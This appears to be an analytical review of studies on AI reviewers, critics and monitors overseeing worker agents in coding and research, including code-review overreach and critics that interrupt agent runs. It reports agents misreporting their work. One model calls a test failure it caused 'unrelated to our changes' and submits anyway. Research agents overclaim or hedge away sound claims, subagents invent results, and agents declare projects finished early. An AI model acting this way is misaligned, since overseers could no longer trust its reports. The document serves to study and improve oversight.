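The share of bad changes is a poor guide to whether debate helped, partly because Nilayam and colleagues counted every change in every round. A model that tried three wrong answers to a problem before finding the right one would add three bad changes and one good one to the count, even though the debate had corrected its answer.

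The Llama model's nine-point loss is puzzling because miscorrections can't lower accuracy, and damage doesn't seem to explain it either. Nilayam and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer, which for this model would be at most eight changes over three repeats of the test. The count of changes leaves out answers that the software couldn't read, so those may account for some of the loss.

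That 2% also fits poorly with the debates run by Wynn and colleagues, where models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The two studies used different models, and Wynn and colleagues often mixed strong models with weak ones, so a worker in their study was more likely to face bad advice, but neither study isolates this as the cause of the difference.

Whether a repair succeeds depends heavily on what the criticism contains. Polat and colleagues reported a repair rate of 80–97% with a check that supplied the correct value. When their second check flagged answers that looked unreliable without correcting them, 46% of the new answers were correct. A model that never learned a compound's formation energy will probably produce another wrong number after such a flag.

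The number of possible answers also affects how often the worker repairs its errors. In the experiment by Ming and colleagues, GPT-4o repaired 66–78% of its wrong answers on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one. It repaired only 4–15% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. A high repair rate on a multiple-choice test may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same loop would perform on open questions or research.

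When Tanveer's worker changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right more often after criticism from the other-family reviewer than after self-review. Better advice may also explain this difference, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

When a worker fails to fix an answer, the reviewer is often at fault, as in most of the Self-Refine failures that Madaan and colleagues examined. An operator can test this by giving the worker a sample of wrong answers, each with a human-written criticism that correctly identifies the error. If the worker fixes most of them, the reviewer needs to improve. If it doesn't, the tasks are probably too hard for the worker.

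### Overreach

A worker can also respond correctly to a criticism and then damage something else. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) calls this overreach and describes an experiment that split the worker's job between two agents. One agent wrote the code, a reviewer commented on it, and the other agent made the fixes without access to the first agent's conversation. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, and hidden tests scored the results.

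In one task, Claude Opus fixed a web browser's colour handling, which had scaled some percentages wrongly. Its code passed every test. The reviewer asked only for more tests, a reasonable request. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding calculation, which made an existing test fail. Sonnet noted the failure but described it as "unrelated to our changes" and submitted the code.

Imbue tested how often review breaks working code, using 15 tasks on which the original code already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues on eight of them. Six were requests for more tests, and Imbue describes the other two as real issues or potential edge cases. After the fixes, one of the 15 programs was broken. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. The requests for tests were not complaints about the code's behaviour, so a reviewer that rarely makes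 false remarks could still lead the worker to break working code.

#### How longer reviews led to larger changes

The worst loss that Imbue reports occurred when the worker received a full review instead of a summary. Opus had reorganised how Ansible, a system-administration tool, connects to a Linux security library, and its code passed 16 of 17 tests. The reviewer pointed out a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Given a short summary of these points, Sonnet fixed all three by changing four lines, and the score stayed at 16. Given the full review, with more than 6,000 characters of explanation, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the score fell to 8, with all nine tests of the new work failing.

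Imbue suggests that the longer analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach, which it then got wrong. The same pattern appeared across 64 trials on 16 tasks:

| Model making the fixes | Review text | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Claude Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

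A few very large changes account for much of these averages. If Imbue divided the trials evenly, each row covers 16, and the change of 343 lines makes up almost half of Sonnet's average with the full review. Without the largest change in each row, Sonnet's averages would be about 26 and 10 lines. The full text still seems to lead to larger edits, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the table. A larger edit also isn't always overreach, since some problems take many lines to fix.

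Imbue originally told the fixing agent to "fix the issues identified", then tried softer prompts that let it skip an issue unless it was confident of the fix. All of them reduced Sonnet's overreach and removed its worst losses, and the exact wording made little difference. Opus had rarely overreached, and its results changed little. However, an agent given the softer prompts may leave hard but real problems unfixed. Imbue recommends giving those to a human, but does not report how many there were.

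Review did not change the mean score by a statistically significant amount, and in more than 70% of trials the score stayed the same. On one task, the original code passed 22 of 23 tests, and both models raised that to 23 with either form of the review. Some fixes also improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure, such as stopping a program from repeating its setup every time it looked up a version number. The experiment is good evidence that overreach happens and can be severe, but it doesn't show that reviewing code makes it worse on average.

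#### When the reviewer rewrites the answer

Some loops skip the worker's response and let the reviewer write the final version. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard programming problems. One model wrote a program. The reviewer read it without running it, then submitted either the same program or a new one.

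| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The gains for Codex's programs were statistically significant. The loss when Codex reviewed Claude's programs was too, though only narrowly (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The difference between the final scores of the two mixed pairings, 89.7% and 82.8%, was not significant.

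Part of this result arises because Claude had only ten failures for a reviewer to fix and 106 working programs to break. When Codex reviewed its own work, it fixed 64% of the failures and broke 7% of the working programs. At those rates, it would have fixed about six of Claude's programs and broken about eight, for a net loss of one or two. The actual net loss was ten, because Codex fixed fewer failures and broke 12% of the working programs. Claude's remaining errors were probably harder to find, and Codex may have been more inclined to change unfamiliar code.

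Xiang and colleagues suspect that Codex tends to start over when it is uncertain, while Claude makes small repairs. They base this on reading individual cases and did not count how often each model rewrote a program. In one case, Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. The prompt may have encouraged rewriting, since it also instructed the model to look for inefficiencies and to return a complete program every time. Xiang and colleagues propose asking the reviewer to decide first whether any change is necessary.

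In at least one case, Codex wrote a sound program but surrounded it with formatting marks that the grading software couldn't read, and Claude's fix was just to remove them. A simple script could do the same, so some of the 18-point gain may be possible without a reviewer.

In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang says "you always want a more capable model to review your work". The experiment gives that rule limited support, because it tested only one pair of models and Codex gained 13 points by reviewing itself. The more capable model may also be more useful as the writer. Claude alone passed 91.4% of the problems at $0.23 each, while Codex with Claude as its reviewer passed 89.7% at $0.44 each.

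## Review and over-caution in research agents

When a worker damages a program, a test will often fail, but research reports rarely come with such a test. A worker can satisfy its reviewer by claiming less, and someone who reads only the final version can't tell that an earlier draft made a more useful claim that was equally well supported.

### Why repeated review favours weaker claims

Suppose a research agent reports that a new training method makes language models better at arithmetic, and the reviewer objects that the agent tested it on only two models. The agent can test more models, which takes time and money and may show that the claim is wrong. Or it can reword the claim to say that the method "may help in some settings", which takes seconds, needs no new results and would answer almost any objection.

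Occasional weakening of a claim adds up over many rounds. If the agent has an 80% chance of answering each objection with new evidence and otherwise weakens the claim, the chance that the claim survives ten objections intact is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The claim won't regain its strength unless the reviewer sometimes asks for a stronger version.

A reviewer that scores only the risk of error can also favor the less valuable claim. Suppose it must choose between a claim that is 95% likely to be true and worth 1 unit to the user if true, and another that is 60% likely to be true and worth 10. It chooses the first because that claim is less likely to be wrong, but the first has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and the second has an expected value of 0.60 × 10 = 6.

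This comparison assumes that a wrong claim costs nothing. If it costs c units, the expected values become 0.95 − 0.05c and 6 − 0.4c, and the safe claim is better only when c is above about 14. A wrong claim about a drug dose could easily cost that much. A wrong guess about which idea to test usually costs one experiment, so a standard that suits a final report may be far too strict at the start of a project. (Leaving the reviewer out during exploration is one response, which a later section discusses.)

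The agent could also keep the bolder claim and say that it is about 60% sure. The reader would then learn what the agent thinks and how far to trust the claim, neither of which a vague claim conveys.

### Conservative reviewers and obedient workers

Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, describe this kind of drift in a research system called Agon. Given a short description of a topic, Agon runs a research project from first idea to finished paper. It pairs each agent that produces work with another that criticises it. At the idea stage, a reviewer scores each research idea and a worker revises it.

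The reviewer tended to give low scores to ideas that would probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked, which Sun and colleagues call reviewer conservatism. The worker showed obedient refinement, accepting every criticism without checking it. In their example, the reviewer had read only the abstract of an existing paper and wrongly objected that the paper conflicted with an idea's claim to be new. The worker changed the idea anyway, and after several rounds it had become a safe and uninteresting proposal for a benchmark.

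The reviewer's caution and the worker's obedience make each other worse. A worker that checked objections would have kept the original idea, and an obedient worker would do less harm with a reviewer that valued ambitious ideas.

To counter the reviewer's bias, Sun and colleagues made it judge likelihood and impact separately. Likelihood is the chance that the idea could become a result good enough for a top conference or journal. Impact is how much the idea would matter in the best case, ignoring feasibility. The reviewer then looks up the score in a table:

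| Likelihood | Exceptional impact | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Medium | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Low | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

An idea loses three points if its likelihood is low rather than high, whatever its impact, and five points if its impact is low rather than exceptional. An unlikely idea of exceptional impact therefore scores higher than a likely idea of low impact, by six points to four. A reviewer that considers only risk would prefer the likely idea.

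The table doesn't address the worker's tendency to accept false objections, and Agon's stopping rule may make that problem worse. The system stops revising an idea once its version number reaches its score minus two, so an idea that scores 9 goes to a seventh version, while one that scores 4 stops at the second. If the worker still accepts false objections, these extra revisions give it more chances to remove what made the best ideas good.

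Sun and colleagues observed both faults while running the system but did not measure them. They report neither how many ideas were affected nor how scores differed with and without the table. They are also inconsistent about the remedy. In one list of failures, they say a prompt change can fix both faults, but in another they include both among failures the system does not currently address.

They also describe research agents giving up too early without any criticism. After one negative result, an agent may conclude that an idea can't work, although a bug is often the likelier explanation. After several failures, it may announce that the project is ready to write up before the main experiments are finished. So a weak final claim is not enough to show that a reviewer weakened it.

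### Two research projects that review did not rescue

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed case. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as they would conference submissions.

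One question, called Personas, was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other, called TabPFN after a model for data in tables, was how to build an alarm for when such a model becomes much less accurate on new data. The alarm must work without the correct answers for that data.

Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer for long periods. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate allowance for computing. A review subagent could see only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also use three outside reviewing tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. Each agent had one paid review from refine.ink,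 the strongest of the three, but only one agent used it.

The review subagent never recommended acceptance. The paper is unclear about how many times it was asked. The introduction refers to "dozens of rounds of revision", the results section gives fifteen, and a timeline shows ten for the TabPFN project alone. The timeline is consistent with a total of fifteen for both projects, but "dozens" is not, unless it includes something else, such as reviews by the outside tools.

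When the reviews criticized the basis of the research, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could describe the paper as honest, without rethinking the data or methods. The most serious problem was that the experiments relied on hand-picked or artificial examples. The reviews identified this problem but listed it among many small complaints, and the agents gave the serious and minor points similar weight.

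Both agents also gave too much weight to the most favourable opinion and cited it in their final reports. It came from the Stanford tool, which recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two tools and the subagent were much more critical.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money does not explain why they chose caveats over experiments. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again.

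The human experts rejected both papers. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, gave it 2 out of 6 and called the prose "dense and heavily hedged". During the project, he noted that the agent's hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one. Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, the lowest score. He praised its honesty but said it sometimes overstated its limitations.

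Nguyen's main objection, however, was that the paper claimed too much. The agent had tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that none worked as an alarm, and concluded that no such signal could work. He called this conclusion "a huge leap". An agent can therefore abandon an ambitious goal too early and still overstate its negative result. Caveats elsewhere in the paper do not fix the overstatement.

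### Did review cause the retreat?

The order of events suggests that review was not the main cause. The table shows when the agents gave up or weakened their claims.

| Project | What the agent gave up | Timing | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | The planned main finding, that trained traits carry over to other behaviours | Before the first review | An early test that found no effect |
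| TabPFN | Every initial idea for an alarm | Before the first review | A series of small failed experiments |
| Personas | The draft's main claim | After the first review | A fair comparison with a rival method, which contradicted it |
| Both | The breadth and firmness of the remaining claims | After the first review | Repeated rejections |

Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within about ten hours. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction afterwards. Dropping the ambitious goals limited what the papers could show more than anything else did, and it happened before the reviewer had seen a draft.

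In the third row, review led to better evidence. After the first review scored the Personas paper 3 out of 10, the agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It also tested a rival method with the same training budget. This fair comparison overturned the paper's main claim, so dropping the claim was not over-cautious.

The best remaining evidence that review did harm is the narrower claims and extra caveats in the last row, which the agents' logs link to the criticism. But the reviewer also objected to excessive caution. It complained that the Personas paper made "no clear positive control claim" and contained "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". The agent had apparently added those hedges to ward off criticism.

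The reviewer subagent's rejections also matched the experts' verdicts, so they weren't false alarms. If anything, the reviewer was too lenient, since it mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that harsher and more accurate reviews might have persuaded the agents to start again. But they point out that both papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one.

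The assignment may have contributed to the weak papers, because each agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the TabPFN agent to write up a negative result. A human researcher with the same early failures might have waited or changed topics.

Most importantly, the study had no control condition without review, and the paper reports no expert scores for the first drafts, so the final papers might have been better or worse than those drafts.

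A second attempt at the TabPFN question suggests that an agent can report a negative finding based on experiments that were too small even without a long series of reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software with the same budgets, spent most of its money trying out hypotheses. It had only a few hundred dollars left for writing, enough for a couple of iterations, but it still reported such a finding. This is only rough evidence, because the model and the software had both changed and this agent had a reviewer too.

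Kirgis and colleagues told the agents from the start that the papers would be judged by NeurIPS standards. The agents may have chosen safer claims before receiving any criticism because they expected it, and the timeline can't rule this out. Testing this would require a control in which the instructions don't mention review.

The graders were also co-authors of the study, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. In their essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that they are known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will soon automate AI research, and that this could influence how they conduct the work. They also say that their co-authors disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an approach and could not make good use of feedback,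 but neither explanation makes the reviewer the original source of the problem.

The study therefore gives good evidence that a weak research project can stay weak even when review correctly identifies its faults. The evidence that review made the research worse is much weaker, and mostly concerns how the agents worded their claims after the first draft.

### Agents that claim too much

Research agents also overstate their results, so removing the reviewer has risks even though it might cure over-caution. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to produce four machine-learning papers with a chain of six agents and little human help. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted after human and AI review.

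The models kept reporting success when experiments had clearly failed. In their write-ups, they called the work "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions", whatever the results were. Trehan and Chopra traced part of the problem to the agent that evaluated the experiments. It read summaries written by the agent that had run them instead of the raw logs, so its evaluations were too optimistic as well. The two humans had to do a separate round of editing to tone down the claims.

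Trehan and Chopra suspect that this habit comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for responses that people like. They did not test that explanation or count how often each failure occurred. The models they studied, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, are older than those in the other studies discussed here.

Newer models may be less prone to overclaiming. Kirgis and colleagues expected exaggerated results and were surprised to see the agents give up attractive claims in favour of negative ones. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. However, the two studies differ in too many ways to show that the models themselves have changed.

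Agon was over-cautious in some cases and overclaimed in others. It turned a bold idea into a dull benchmark, but its agents also treated a trial of five attempts as a finished result. They reported that a robot-control model was learning because its training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although the robot had never completed the task. A system can therefore be too timid in choosing what to study and too confident in reporting what it found, and an operator cannot correct both by adjusting a single setting.

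AI reviewers do not reliably prevent overclaiming either. Sun and colleagues cite SoundnessBench (2026), a test in which language model judges rated 74% of poorly supported research submissions as sound. Such a reviewer would let many exaggerated claims through, even if it also discouraged ambitious ideas.

### A critic that improved the measurements

Criticism can improve a research question without making it less ambitious. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports five complete projects in which an AI agent chose its own question about a societal or environmental problem, ran the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. The agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions per project and sent the best five to a critic, GPT-6 Astra, without revealing its own scores or favourite.

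The critic raised 119 points across the five projects, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. These points changed how the agent would compare or measure things in every project, but never which question it chose. One project estimated changes in the variety of crops grown in Switzerland. The agent had planned to calibrate its method on a computer-made map and then check the results against the same map. Any error in the map would have affected both steps, so the check would have missed it. After the critique, the agent used farmers' declarations instead.

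The rules partly explain why the choice of question never changed. The agent had to check any earlier research that the critic cited and record a reason for accepting or declining each point. It could not use the critic's rankings or suggestions for new topics as grounds to keep or drop a question. It chose a question by adding up scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. The total did not include feasibility, though the agent had to narrow and rescore any question that seemed barely feasible. The critic could therefore point out a flaw in a measurement but had little power to push the agent towards a safer topic.

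Even with these rules, two outside AI reviewers gave the finished papers average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5, and most of their judgements put the papers below the level of a top conference. Fujimura did not compare papers produced with and without the critic, so the experiment shows what the critic changed but not whether those changes improved the papers.

A separate reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, reran each study after the first draft. It made 40 criticisms in all, and the agent adopted 29 fully and 11 partly. The agent's failure to reject any of them looks a little like the obedience seen in Agon, but it was clearly right to back down in at least one case.

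In that project, the agent tested whether AI-generated summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar patterns of flooding. It reported an improvement in its draft, but its planned controls, including one with the summaries shuffled at random, had produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying its claim in such a case, but it did not apply the rule in the draft's abstract. After the review, it wrote that it had not established any improvement from the summaries.

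### Telling justified caution from over-caution

In the wetlands project, the agent was right to weaken its claim even though it hadn't run a new experiment. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent is over-cautious whenever it weakens a claim without new evidence. The weaker claim is over-cautious only if all the evidence available at that point, including results the agent already had but ignored, supports a stronger one.

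To apply the test, the operator needs a log of how each claim changes. For every revision, it should record the old and new wording, the objection, the evidence available before and after, and the worker's reason for the change. Fujimura's system already keeps much of this, because it lists each claim with its evidence and saves both the first and final versions of the paper. The entries in such a log might fall into these groups:

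| Change to the claim | Evidence | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or stronger | A new test supports it | The worker answered the objection |
| Weaker | A new test contradicts it | Justified caution |
| Weaker | Existing results already contradicted it | Justified caution, and the first draft overclaimed |
| Weaker | The evidence is unchanged and supports the original claim | Over-caution |
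| Weaker | An affordable test could settle the matter, but the worker did not run it | A possible case of over-caution |
| Unchanged | The objection is sound and the worker has no answer | Overclaiming |

A grader then has to judge whether the claim fits its evidence. The grader should see the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which came first, and rate each as too strong, about right or too weak. It helps to judge separately how certain the claim is, how large an effect it describes and how widely it is meant to apply. The TabPFN paper shows why, since it stated many careful limitations but applied its negative conclusion far too widely.

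The ratings let the operator count how many claims review repaired and how many it damaged, as with ordinary answers. Suppose a report makes 40 claims, of which 30 fit the evidence and 10 are too strong. Review corrects 6 of the 10 but makes 9 of the other 30 too weak, so the number that fit the evidence falls from 30 to 27. An operator who counted only the claims that were too strong would see a drop from 10 to 4 and conclude that the review had worked well. The main finding matters more than a detail, so the operator should report changes to it separately.

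A simpler warning sign is the share of serious objections that the worker answers only by editing the text. If that share is high while much of the budget remains unspent, as in the projects that Kirgis and colleagues describe, the worker is probably choosing the easier response. A high share isn't conclusive, however, because some objections need only a change of wording.

The operator can also test directly whether the worker accepts objections without checking them. After confirming that a claim is well supported, the operator sends the worker a false objection to it, such as a supposed conflict with a paper that doesn't cover the subject. A careful worker reads the paper and keeps the claim. The test should also include sound objections.

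None of these checks shows whether the agent would have retreated without a reviewer. Testing that requires running the agent on the same question without review, but with the same total budget, including the reviewer's cost. For an ordinary task, the worker's first answer can serve as the control. A research agent may spend days on experiments after its first draft, so the control has to continue for just as long. Individual runs vary a lot, so one pair of papers would prove little. At $3,000 per run, testing ten questions with and without review would cost up to $60,000, not including experiments and expert graders.

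A cheaper method is to copy the project, including all its files, after the first draft. One copy of the agent continues with the reviewer's criticism. The other gets the same remaining time and money, but only a plain instruction to improve the paper. Graders who don't know which version is which then rate the claims in both. If only the reviewed version contains claims that are too weak for the evidence, the criticism is probably to blame. If both do, the operator should look for the cause in the agent's own habits or its instructions. This comparison can't detect losses before the first draft, when both agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up their best ideas. Measuring those losses still takes a separate run from the beginning.

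## Critics that interrupt a task or steer a search

A critic that intervenes during a task changes the agent's next step, and every later step builds on that change. The agent may never reach the answer it would have given alone, so measuring the critic's effect requires a separate run without review, and the two runs may also differ by chance.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic to monitor agents as they worked and estimate, after each action, the chance that the run would fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from other runs, each labelled by whether its run eventually succeeded.

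On tasks new to it, the critic reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This means a random step from a failed run had a 94% chance of getting a higher risk estimate than a random step from a successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

When the estimated risk passed 60%, one version of the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other kept the action and added a warning to reconsider. In both cases, the agent got no explanation of what was wrong. Vasudev and colleagues tested each version with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, for four setups in total.

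The table gives the percentage of tasks three agents completed without the critic and in the best and worst of those setups. HotPotQA, described earlier, tests combining facts. GAIA consists of assistant tasks that often need web searches and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores.

| Tasks | Agent | No critic | Best setup | Worst setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
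| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Even in the best setup, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. GLM-4.7 lost zero to four points on HotPotQA. GAIA had only 30 tasks, too few to detect changes of less than about 12 points, so the other two agents' losses there could be due to chance.

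On ALFWorld, where the agents failed on 84–94% of tasks, the critic raised the Qwen agent's success rate by 2.8 points. The evidence for this gain is weak because this was the best of four setups. The reported p-value is 0.014, but unless Vasudev and colleagues already corrected for that choice, it should be about 0.056.

### Why accurate warnings did harm

A critic with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC measures how well the critic ranks steps, not how many pass the 60% threshold. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, the Qwen agent answered 58 correctly on its own. When the critic was added, it intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions, which must have included at least 36 of the 58 that the agent had answered correctly alone.

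The training labels also limited what the critic could detect. They recorded how a run ended, so a high risk estimate means the run will probably fail, but the last action may still have been sensible. Undoing a sensible action uses a step without fixing the problem.

Vasudev and colleagues traced all the losses they analysed to tasks that the agent had solved within two steps without the critic. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent started searching instead. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the critic, MiniMax-M2.1 left 46% of HotPotQA questions unanswered, up from 3%. A higher step limit might therefore have reduced the harm.

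The critic's accuracy made little difference. In a separate test on HotPotQA, the Qwen agent scored 57% alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random moments. (The main results put the same setup at almost 55%, so a gap of two points means little.)

How the agent reacts seems to matter more. Without the correction for overconfidence, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 received similar numbers of interventions, 2.5 and 2.8 per task. Yet GLM-4.7 lost at most three points on HotPotQA in those setups, while MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 26. Having the agent's own model add an explanation to the warning did not reliably help either. The Qwen agent's score rose from 50% to 54%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 37% to 25%.

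Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect predictor would achieve by counting only the interventions on runs that would otherwise have failed. The gains on HotPotQA were 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Such a predictor never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, so these gains imply that only 11–18% of failures became successes. This limit applies to undoing an action without explaining the problem, and a critic that also suggests an alternative might repair more.

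### How firm is a measured damage rate?

Vasudev and colleagues used a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks to predict whether the critic would help the Qwen agent. The critic's repair rate was 12% and its damage rate 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Without the critic, the agent failed on 89% of the tasks, so the researchers predicted a gain.

However, 11% of the pilot's 50 tasks is only about five. The pilot's figures are consistent with three passes through the tasks, in which 16 runs succeeded without the critic and nine of those failed with it. A standard 95% interval for nine out of 16 is about 33% to 77%. If the repair rate were exactly 12%, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 73% to 87%. The true uncertainty is larger because the 16 successes came from a handful of tasks.

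The agent's 89% failure rate is just above that range, so the decision to use the critic was defensible. For an agent that failed on 80% of tasks, the same pilot would be inconclusive. The pilot also overstated the benefit of undoing actions, which was 4.7 points in the pilot but at most 2.1 in the full test of 202 tasks.

Chance also inflates both rates, because two runs of the same task can end differently even if the critic does nothing. Vasudev and colleagues found that always picking the better of two unaided runs would raise the Qwen agent's HotPotQA score by 11 points. So in about 11 of every 100 tasks, the second run succeeded where the first had failed, and the reverse should happen about as often.

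In the pass described above, the critic's run had seven repairs and 11 damages, so chance alone could explain all the damages. In another comparison in the same paper, two unaided runs disagreed on only eight tasks, or about four in each direction, which would explain roughly a third of the damages. Chance adds about equally to repairs and damages, so it doesn't bias the overall change in score, but it can distort the break-even rate. An operator can measure the contribution of chance by running the agent twice without the critic and counting the results that change.

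The total scores in this study are more reliable than its damage counts. For MiniMax-M2.1, an appendix lists 61 repairs and 62 damages across HotPotQA and GAIA. Those counts would leave the score almost unchanged, which contradicts the reported losses of 26 to 30 points.

### Errors that agents fix on their own

Even a correct warning may be unnecessary if the agent would have fixed the error itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents fixed 725 of them on their own, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46%. A critic that interrupts a better agent may therefore be more likely to interrupt a repair already under way.

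Waiting for an agent to fix its own errors also has risks. Some repairs took dozens of steps, and agents that fixed only some of their errors completed 18% of tasks, compared with 60% for those that fixed them all. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that looks at the steps up to an error and estimates whether the agent will fix it. It caught 59–75% of the errors that persisted, depending on the agent. They did not run any interventions, so it is unclear whether intervening based on its predictions would improve results.

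Models tend to step in too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models acting as teachers intervened early and often on brain teasers, even when the student would have found the answer alone. Human teachers waited longer. But human opinion is an unreliable standard for timing, since the annotators in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) agreed poorly on when to interrupt an agent. Comparing final results with and without the critic avoids relying on such opinions.

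### Interruptions that helped

Specific advice given at a clear sign of trouble can work much better than a vague warning. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) monitored agents as they repaired software, using fixed rules to flag behaviour such as repeating an action or submitting a fix without testing it. The system then sent the agent a standard message or had a stronger model suggest the next step. For serious problems, it also blocked the agent's action.

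The table shows the percentage of issues that each agent resolved on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Liu and colleagues compared their system with advice at fixed intervals and with a method that studies an earlier attempt, writes a new plan and restarts the agent.

| Agent | No advice | New plan at the start | Advice every five steps | Advice when a rule is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
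| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.2 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

These results show that interrupting an agent isn't harmful in itself. MiniMax-M2.5 gained five points on another test, SWE-bench Verified, even though it already resolved 74% of issues. An interruption can do little harm to an agent that has been repeating the same action, whereas many of the HotPotQA agents were about to answer correctly.

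Some of the gain probably came from the advising model's greater ability, but the standard messages without a second model still produced a gain of two to six points. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) also reports improvements of 6.9% to 23.5% from a rule-based monitor, although it tested the monitor only on cases in which agents had shown problems.

The new plan was the riskiest form of advice. An agent can recover more easily from a wrong suggestion about the next step than from a wrong plan for the whole task. Two of the three agents did worse with the new plan. In one case, the plan was to edit a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and then stopped without a fix, although it had solved the same issue before.

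### Criticising the plan or the result

Early criticism also carries a risk in research. In *HEUREKABENCH*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) gave an agent 50 open-ended questions about biological data and scored its answers from 1 to 5 against published findings. They placed a critic either right after the agent's first plan or at the end of its analysis, where the critic could ask for further work.

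The table shows average scores with two models running the agent. It groups the questions by their score without a critic: low (up to 2), middle (above 2 and up to 4) and high (above 4). The rows for all questions average three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Model | Questions | No critic | Critic after the plan | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | All 50 | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
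| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 low | 1.32 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
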